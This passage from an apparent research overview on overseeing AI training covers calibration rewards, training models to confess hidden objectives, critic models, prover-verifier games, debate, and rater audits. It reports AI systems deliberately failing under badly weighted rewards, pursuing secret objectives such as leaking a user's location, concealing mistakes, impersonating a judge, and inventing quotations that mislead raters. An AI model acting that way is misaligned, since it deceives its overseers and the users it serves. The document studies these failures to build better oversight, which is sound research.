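| True chance of being right | Correctness minus squared error | Squared error alone | Correctness minus twice the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
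| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.72 |

A policy can always get the reward in the top row by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. If the reward consists only of the squared-error penalty, this beats any honest attempt that is less than certain. If the penalty has twice the weight of correctness, deliberate failure beats an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has a similar problem because its penalties have no limit. When it is added to correctness at equal weight, deliberate failure earns more than an honest attempt if the chance of being right is below about 65%.

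*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how these rewards relate to the penalty for wrong answers. Stating a confidence of 0.6 amounts to answering at every threshold below 0.6 and abstaining at every threshold above it. Averaging the resulting scores over all thresholds $t$, with weight $2(1-t)$, gives a stated confidence $c$ a reward of $1-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, the same reward that Damani and colleagues use.

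### Experiments with calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where a typical answer requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one paragraph from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. They trained another copy of the model for correctness alone.

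Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

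Adding the calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point. On the unfamiliar datasets, training for correctness alone worsened calibration, while the combined reward roughly halved the calibration error. After a separate training run on mathematics, calibration error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with correctness alone, at nearly the same accuracy.

A model can be well calibrated without identifying which of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 62% of the time could report 62% confidence on every question and have no calibration error. Its average squared error would be about 0.235. The trained model's squared error was 0.21, down from 0.37 with the correctness reward, so lowering confidence on every question could account for much of the improvement.

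A more useful figure for a developer who wants to find errors is how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. For the model with the combined reward, this was 69% on HotpotQA, where chance would give 50%. The correctness-trained model reached 72% when the researchers used the average probability it assigned to the words of its answer instead of its stated confidence. On the other datasets, stated confidence did better, at 68% against 60%. Neither measure is accurate enough for a developer to send experts only the low-confidence answers, so experts should also check a random sample that includes confident ones.

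Asking a model to analyze its uncertainty improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. When the correctness-trained model wrote the same kind of analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

Stated confidences also allow one check that needs no answer key. If a model gives different answers to the same question and only one can be right, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. A model that is 70% confident in one date of birth and 60% confident in another for the same person must be overconfident in at least one. Damani and colleagues found sums close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, even with the combined reward. The check can't detect a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

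Tan and colleagues tested how the balance in the reward affects accuracy. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the squared error or the logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero. When they rewarded correctness too but counted the squared error double, accuracy on modified HotpotQA was lower than with correctness-only training, falling from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. The larger drop on hard questions is what the table above would predict, since those are the questions where deliberate failure earns more reward. When they counted the squared error once, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of correctness-only training on every dataset.

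The doubled penalty destroyed accuracy on one mathematics dataset but barely affected it on another, so a short trial on a single dataset could miss the fault.

A sound reward formula can also fail when the policy samples too few different confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the algorithm learns only from the values the policy samples. If a policy reports 95% confidence almost every time, the reward has few lower values to reinforce, even when lower values would be more accurate.

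### Why the method needs an answer key

In these experiments, a reference answer determined whether each response was correct. If raters decide instead, $z$ records whether they approve, and the average reward becomes $a^2 - (c-a)^2$, where $a$ is the chance that they approve and $c$ is the model's stated confidence. The best confidence to state is then the chance of approval.

Suppose raters accept a popular misconception 80% of the time and its correction only 50% of the time. The policy earns 0.64 on average if it gives the misconception and states 80% confidence. If it gives the correction, it earns at most 0.25 on average, by stating 50% confidence, and zero on average if it states full confidence. The policy therefore learns to state the misconception with 80% confidence. When the developer checks its stated confidence against the raters' verdicts, it looks perfectly calibrated.

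A developer who has measured the raters' errors could try to correct for them. If raters accept a share $f$ of wrong answers (their false positive rate) and reject a share $m$ of correct ones, then

$$a = q(1-m) + (1-q)f, \qquad q = \frac{a-f}{1-m-f}$$

With $f = 0.3$ and $m = 0.1$, an approval rate of 66% corresponds to a 60% chance of being right. But this assumes that raters err equally often on every kind of answer. For the misconception above, their false positive rate is 80% rather than 30%, so the formula would put its chance of being true at 83%. Training makes this worse, because the policy gets more reward for the wrong answers that raters tend to accept.

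Automatic grading has errors too. Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer on HotpotQA, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong. Tan and colleagues warn that noise in the grading may affect the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model would then report its chance of passing the grader, which is lower than its chance of being right if the grader is too strict.

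A developer can still train on questions with reliable answer keys and hope that the policy stays calibrated on questions without them. But calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, even though those datasets also consist of questions with known answers. Legal advice and research summaries are much further from the training data. Raters could judge such work more reliably with better assistance, such as a critic that points out errors, but the policy would still learn to predict whatever verdict they gave.

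### Training a model to admit a hidden objective

A confidence score indicates how likely an answer is to be right. But a model that runs commands or makes bookings can also do something it shouldn't and leave that out of its report, like the agent in the earlier example that suppressed error messages. The developer then needs an honest account of what the model did and why.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to obtain such accounts by training a model to admit ordinary mistakes, using example conversations rather than a reward. GPT-4.1 generated 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and a false answer. In each conversation, the assistant gave one of the two answers, the user asked whether it was true, and the assistant replied honestly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the false answers, so it learned both to make mistakes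 and to admit them. They call this self-report fine-tuning.

They then gave the model longer tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with instructions to pursue a hidden objective and keep it confidential. In one task, the model organised a day trip for the user while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it booked flights only with American Airlines, even though this was far more expensive. The researchers also ran each task without a hidden objective, then asked the model whether it had one.

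The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs that had no hidden objective. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98. When asked follow-up questions, it revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, this held even when the researchers gave the model a harmless objective to confess to instead.

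Fine-tuning made the model admit its hidden objectives, but the model still pursued them as successfully as before. It also reported its instructions whether or not it had carried them out, so its confession was not a reliable account of its actions. Opening with a multiple-choice question worked better than asking directly what the secret objective was, and asking about hidden objectives worked better than asking whether the model had caused harm.

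The training also made the model less obedient in general, which may explain some of the effect, because the model had to disobey an instruction to keep the objective secret in order to confess. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the fine-tuned model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think the drop in obedience probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause.

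A developer can avoid these side effects by fine-tuning a separate copy to answer questions about the working model's transcripts, leaving the working model unchanged. In the experiment, the copy detected hidden objectives slightly less well and recovered fewer details. It also lost its resistance to the harmless cover story.

### Would a model admit a mistake that nobody can check?

Rewards alone give little reason to expect a model to report mistakes that nobody else can discover. Suppose the model loses 1 point for admitting a mistake and 10 points for concealing one that the developer then finds. Admitting the mistake gives a higher expected reward when the chance of discovery is above 10%. If nobody can discover the mistake, the model loses nothing by concealing it and still loses a point by admitting it. Removing the penalty for admissions would only make the two rewards equal. Rewarding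 admissions would encourage the model to confess to mistakes it never made, and the developer couldn't check those confessions either.

Honesty about such mistakes would therefore have to carry over from cases that the developer can check. But training on those cases could teach the model to report everything it believes is a mistake, or only the mistakes that someone could discover. Both habits produce the same admissions on school-level questions, where anyone can look up the answer. Lang and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in comparisons, where different rewards fit the same data.

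One experiment by Li and colleagues gives some support to the more hopeful possibility. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer, which they took as a sign that it believed that answer. When they trained it to admit that these answers were wrong, in line with the answer key, most of the improvement in admitting hidden objectives disappeared. When they instead trained it to say the answers were true, in line with its apparent belief, much of the improvement returned. The habit that carried over therefore seems to have depended more on whether the admissions matched the model's beliefs than on whether they matched the key.

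This suggests that the training could help expose mistakes that the model recognises and nobody else can see. But mislabelled training examples could also do more harm than usual. If raters share a misconception that the model doesn't have, labels based on their verdicts would train it to contradict its own beliefs, and the effect mostly vanished under that condition. No amount of this training would expose an error that the model believes, because an honest report would repeat the error.

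The training also worked only when the mistakes were the model's own. When Li and colleagues inserted false answers into the conversation and trained the model only to admit them, not to produce them, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives in any task.

The main weakness of the evidence is that every hidden objective was written in the model's instructions. The model may have treated those instructions as visible to the questioner, and then its confessions would be consistent with either habit. An objective learned in training would not appear in the conversation, and the model might be unable to describe it. Li and colleagues caution that their results might not extend to such objectives.

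A developer could distinguish the two habits by planting mistakes that only the developer knows about. In half the conversations, the model would see that someone will review a full log, and in the other half, that no log exists. With 100 planted mistakes in each half, admission rates of 90% and 80% would differ by about two standard errors, enough to suggest that the model admits more when it expects to be found out. The developer would have to keep the planted cases out of training, or the model could learn to confess in conversations that look like the test. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a capable model might suspect in both halves that the developer had planted the mistake and was watching.

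## Rewarding a critic for finding errors

A policy can only report the mistakes it recognises, and it gains little by reporting those that nobody else could find. A developer can instead reward a second model, called a critic, for pointing out flaws in the policy's output that a rater can check. Training the critic produces evidence of flaws in the output rather than only a judgement of its quality, as in ordinary RLHF.

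In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a user wanted a Python function that opens only files inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with the directory's path. The critic pointed out that a file in a directory whose name begins the same way would pass this check. A rater who had missed the problem could confirm it in a minute by trying a file in "/safedir2".

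### Setting the critic's reward

Suppose the critic earns 1 point for a flaw that the rater accepts and loses $c$ points for one that the rater rejects. Reporting a flaw then raises the critic's expected score only when the chance of acceptance is greater than $c/(1+c)$, as with the penalty for wrong answers described earlier. Without a penalty, the critic does best by reporting every flaw that has any chance of being accepted.

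Now let $u$ be the share of real flaws that raters accept and $v$ the share of invented ones. On average, the reward favours reporting real flaws and leaving out invented ones only if

$$v < \frac{c}{1+c} < u$$

If raters accept 85% of real flaws and 30% of invented ones, any penalty between 0.43 and 5.7 points discourages inventing flaws without discouraging real reports. If the critic learns to invent flaws that raters accept 90% of the time, any penalty large enough to discourage the inventions would also discourage the real reports. A developer can measure both acceptance rates by showing raters real and made-up criticisms of outputs whose flaws are already known.

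The developer also has to choose how to judge the criticisms. Human raters are too slow to judge each one during training, so developers usually use a reward model that imitates the raters, though imperfectly. A weaker language model is another option. Where an answer key exists, it is more reliable than either model.

The same model can be both author and critic. The critic then has all the author's knowledge, perhaps including which parts of the answer are doubtful, but it also shares the author's misconceptions. A critic with different pretraining is less likely to share them.

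Finally, the developer can use the critic only to help raters, or also train the author against it. Training against the critic teaches the author to avoid the flaws that the critic reports. It may also teach the author to make mistakes that the critic misses, so the critic has to keep training too.

### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't name

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human examples to summarise passages and criticise summaries. They then asked people to list the flaws in a set of summaries, including some that other people had written to be misleading. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time when they could see the model's criticisms, compared with 27% when they couldn't. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms people listed with help to be valid, and 73% of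 those listed without it, so people were not accepting everything the model wrote.

The researchers also tested whether the model could name the flaws it recognised. They had it write two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways. One method used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw, and the other used its written criticisms, with a person judging how serious each one was. On summaries, choosing by the estimate gave better answers than choosing by the criticisms, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. The model could apparently tell that some answers were worse without writing a criticism that a person would accept.

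The gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but it was reversed on addition and on reading comprehension questions, where a flaw is a wrong digit or option. A gap also doesn't prove that the model was withholding a specific criticism. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries tend to be poor, which is useful evidence but not a flaw anyone could check. Even so, if the model rates an answer as probably flawed but can't identify a flaw, the answer is worth sending to an expert.

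### Training on inserted bugs

Rating criticisms of ordinary code is difficult because the rater may not know whether an obscure complaint is right or whether the critic missed something worse. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

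Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what the bug was. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings and trained a critic, CriticGPT, against it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in an automated evaluation. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made. The 63% figure is a better guide to practice, because the inserted bugs were more severe on average and differed from a model's natural mistakes.

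CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT did but more often than people. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + w \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

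A larger $w$ selects longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of $w$ would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate RLHF project for each value. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented ones.

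Later work has looked for more natural training examples. *Critique to Verify* (2025), for instance, uses a model's own errors. It describes collecting the solutions the model wrote during its training and having a small language model criticise them with access to the correct solution.

Other work tries to stop the critic from inventing flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a critic of mathematical proofs that earned reward for matching an expert's score. It could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score while listing flaws that didn't exist. The developers therefore trained another model to check whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score, and included the result in the critic's reward. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to images, where marking a flaw with a box worked better than describing it in words. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains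 the critic in two stages so that it learns both to tell good answers from bad ones and to give useful feedback.

### When most outputs are sound

Most of the code in CriticGPT's training data contained an inserted bug, but in ordinary use most outputs may be sound. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and that a critic flags 80% of the flawed outputs and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 80 flawed outputs and 180 sound ones, so only 31% of its 260 flags are right. In general,

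$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,s}$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs that are flawed, $h$ is the share of flawed outputs that the critic flags, and $s$ is the share of sound outputs that it flags. The table shows how the same critic performs as $p$ changes.

| Outputs that are flawed | Flags that are right | Unflagged outputs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
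| 25% | 57% | 8% |
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 2% | 8% | 0.5% |

A developer who tests the critic on a set where half the outputs are flawed will overestimate how far to trust its flags if the policy's outputs are flawed less often than that. The flags also become less reliable as the policy improves and makes fewer errors, even if the critic stays the same.

If 10% of outputs are flawed, a developer who lowered the reward of every flagged output would penalise more than two sound outputs for each flawed one. The flags are more useful for deciding what experts should read. The 260 flagged outputs include 80 flawed ones, while 260 chosen at random would include about 26. If the experts accept 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the invented ones, 80% of the outputs they mark down will be flawed. They would still need to read a random sample of unflagged outputs to find out what the critic misses.

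McAleese and colleagues ran a similar check on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic therefore helped find bad answers, although about three quarters of its reports did not substantially change the rating. Some of the increase may have come from raters who believed flaws the critic had invented.

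### Training the author to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the model that writes the answers to make them checkable by a weaker model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answers, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

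The researchers then alternated between training a solver and training a small verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. In its "helpful" role, the solver was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The next verifier trained on solutions from both roles, so it learned to reject tricks that had worked before. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky solver could also supply flawed examples for training critics, in place of contractors who insert bugs.

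When the verifier used about a thousandth of the solver's pretraining compute, the helpful solver became more accurate, and its solutions stayed as easy for people to judge as the starting model's. However, its accuracy improved only half as much as it did when the solver was trained for correct answers alone. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding it by first training the solver for correctness, then training a separate "translator" to make its solutions easy to check.

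When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the solver's compute, training was unstable and produced a weak solver. When the two were the same size, the solver became accurate but hard for people to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

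This method needs an answer key to train the verifier and to reward the solver in each role. A developer would have to hope that the solver also writes checkable solutions on tasks without a key. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset, so they could not test this.

### Debate as a training signal

Debate can train an author without an answer key. In the original proposal (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false answer gives the opponent something to attack.

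*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early test. The debaters argued about short stories that the judge could see only through quotations they selected. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that covers this work, the speaker says debate was the only protocol tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. But the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and they wouldn't have that advantage in many real tasks.

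In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage and used debate to train the author. One model learned to act as both author and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The author wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and a weaker model, the judge, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If a share $r$ of the votes favoured the author, the author's reward was $r$ and the critic's was $1-r$. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

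Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Its effect after the peak is more useful to a developer. Without the critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the author learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps, so a developer without an answer key would have less need to stop training at the right point.

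The critic did not become honest, because conceding that a solution was correct could only lower its reward. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

A dishonest critic can still improve the author. Suppose the judge alone accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the critic's objections lower these rates to 70% and 20%. The author's advantage from being correct then grows from 35 percentage points to 50, even though the judge rejects more correct answers. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject every answer, the advantage disappears.

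Kenton and colleagues came close to this in preliminary runs, where the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost all problems. Limiting each critique to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the author's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with spurious complaints. A developer could use such a critic to train the author but could not rely on its complaints to show what is wrong with an answer.

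In preliminary runs, using a critic that did not train alongside the author worked no better than using no critic. Showing the judge two solutions side by side made overoptimisation start sooner.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply nearly restored the accuracy reached with the ordinary judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debate without training on it, found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critique as a claim to verify instead of testimony to summarise.

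### Can the critic overfit to the raters?

The main objection to rewarding critics is that their reward has the same weakness as the policy's. It depends on whether raters accept a criticism, and a false one can be convincing. As training continues, the critic can learn which false criticisms raters believe, which raises $v$. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones. They did not test whether training a coding model on critic-assisted ratings improves it. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts it.

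The usual reply is that a specific flaw is easier to check than a whole answer. Saunders and colleagues argue, for example, that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. If so, $v$ should stay well below $u$ even when the critic tries many invented flaws.

The evidence for this is mixed. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people agreed about which of two criticisms was better only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about answers. McAleese and colleagues got better agreement by telling raters what the bug was, which is impossible for a new output. In the debate experiment, made-up quotations swayed the weakened judge even though they would have been easy to check against the solution. Before a critique reaches the judge, a developer could have a program check every quotation and run any test the critic proposes.

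Whether the reply holds depends mostly on what the critic can show the rater.

| Task | What the critic can show | Is it easier to check than the whole answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An input that makes the program fail | Yes, but less so if the bug is spread across many lines |
| Mathematics with written steps | A step that doesn't follow | Yes, if the rater is judging the reasoning |
| Summary of a document | A passage that the summary contradicts or leaves out | Yes for contradictions, but raters may disagree about which omissions matter |
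| An agent's report of its own actions | A line in the log that the report leaves out | Only if the rater and the critic can see the full log |
| Advice on economic policy | A doubtful assumption | Often not, because checking the assumption may be as hard as the original question |
| Matters of taste or values | A feature that some people dislike | No, because raters can disagree without either being wrong |

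The mathematics row depends on what the judge has to decide. In the debate experiment, the judge had to say whether the final answer was correct. A wrong step did not determine that, so the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

A flaw that is easy to check may still fail to persuade raters who share the author's mistake. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of a stronger model. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve.

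Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is only a little better than random guessing. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. A developer who plans to use a model as the judge should therefore test that model in this way first.

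The debaters in this experiment had not trained against their judges, so the results don't show how well people would resist a critic that had. A developer can check this during training by regularly remeasuring $u$ and $v$, using errors the current critic invents for outputs with known flaws. If $v$ rises towards $u$, the critic is learning to persuade the raters instead of informing them.

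## Checking whether approval has risen faster than correctness

The critic's reward, like the policy's, usually depends on what raters accept, so training can raise approval without improving the work. A developer can check for this by measuring the approval and correctness of outputs from before and after training, then comparing how much each changed.

### Running the audit

1. Choose questions that had no role in training or in deciding when to stop it, and have people establish the right answers without a time limit.
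2. Have the policy from before training and the policy from after it answer every question.
3. Show the outputs to raters in random order, without saying which policy wrote them. Give the raters the same time and tools as the people who supplied the training data. No rater should see a question twice, because the first judgement would help with the second.
4. Compare the verdicts with the right answers. For each policy, report approval (the share of outputs that raters accept), correctness and the false positive rate.

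The approval rate alone is ambiguous because it depends on how often the policy is right and on both kinds of rater error. The table shows three ways approval could rise from 55% to 65%.

| | Correct outputs | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Approval | Raters' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% | 35% |
| The policy makes fewer mistakes | 83% | 70% | 40% | 65% | 32% |
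| The policy explains its correct answers better | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 25% |
| The policy makes its wrong answers more convincing | 50% | 70% | 60% | 65% | 45% |

A developer who saw only the approval figures could not tell the last row from the two above it.

The false positive rate can also mislead if training changes which questions the policy gets wrong. Suppose the starting policy makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Raters accept 20% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones, so the false positive rate is 40%. If training removes every obvious error and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 60%, even though raters accept 30 wrong answers instead of 40. The developer can avoid this by calculating the rate only on questions that both the starting policy and the trained policy got wrong.

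It also helps to have two raters judge some of the same outputs and to report how often they agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers which found that most left this figure out of their methods sections. If agreement is low, a small change in approval could easily be noise, though high agreement wouldn't show that the raters were right.

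Easier checks don't replace the established answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels was enough to halve the reward signal, but it barely changed the reward models' accuracy on pairs of responses, which is the standard check. Asking raters to confirm their choices may not help much either. When Wu secretly swapped people's preferences, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

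### An audit of two tasks

Wen and colleagues, whose three rewards appeared at the start, ran an audit of this kind on two tasks. The first used QuALITY, which asks questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had settled each answer. The researchers kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. In the second task, the policy wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

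Both policies had 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, the researchers tried two proxy rewards, a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the proxy accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests.

The QuALITY raters were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per answer and could read the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining raters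 were probably more careful than many of the people who label training data.

For each dataset, the raters judged both policies' outputs on 250 questions. They stated their confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

| Proxy reward in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
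| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, raters ended up being wrong more than half the time on a question with two options.

Lower effort doesn't explain the rise in rater errors. On QuALITY, raters used the full three minutes for both policies. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible raters don't explain the rise either, since the error rate increased for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three settings.

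Another experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. The researchers trained the policies on actual correctness, then had raters judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the proxy rewards.

The raters' comments suggest what the policies had learned. On a question about open-access journals, the trained policy supported the wrong answer with an invented quotation full of economic figures, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained policy's program for one programming problem passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting policy's program was also wrong and passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let the rater find the error. In general, the trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions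 and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests.

An automatic detector may not be able to replace the raters. Wen and colleagues tried one that reads a model's internal activations, and it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained policy. In earlier work, a similar detector had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Developers can't rely on reading a few outputs either, because they can be misled by the same arguments as the raters.

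The way raters were paid is worth changing. Raters who claimed full confidence in their verdict on a program earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" always earned $2. A rater who thought they had an even chance of being right would therefore expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" and warn that the stated confidences aren't true probabilities. A developer who wants to know how sure raters are should pay them using a proper scoring rule.

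### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2025) inspected the experiment's code and found problems that change what the QuALITY results mean. When they reran the experiment, the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original, but the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Even the starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released chose B on 88.5% of questions.

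The explanation seems to be that neither the policy nor the reward models had what they needed. During training, the code gave both reward models the question, the options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

The policy saw only the beginning of each story, because the code cut the text to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the extracts contained enough information to determine the answer, and GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of them as insufficient. A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would score about 57%, compared with roughly 52% before training. Partial clues might have raised that ceiling a little. Still, the finding that correctness hardly improved is much less informative, because there was so little room for improvement.

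The original paper doesn't make clear whether the task-specific reward model was given the story. An appendix table leaves the story out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, and the policy was given an extract.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. This time the proxy reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had ended at about 50%.

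The researchers had changed the model, the prompts and the access to full stories all at once, so it was hard to tell which change mattered. They then kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the policy needed the stories to learn the task. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for that pattern. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed as well.

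Their test for reward hacking is also narrower than the audit's, because they looked for a rising reward together with falling accuracy. If the reward rose while accuracy stayed flat, their test wouldn't detect a problem, but the developer would still have a policy that looks better but is no more accurate.

### The reply, and what survives

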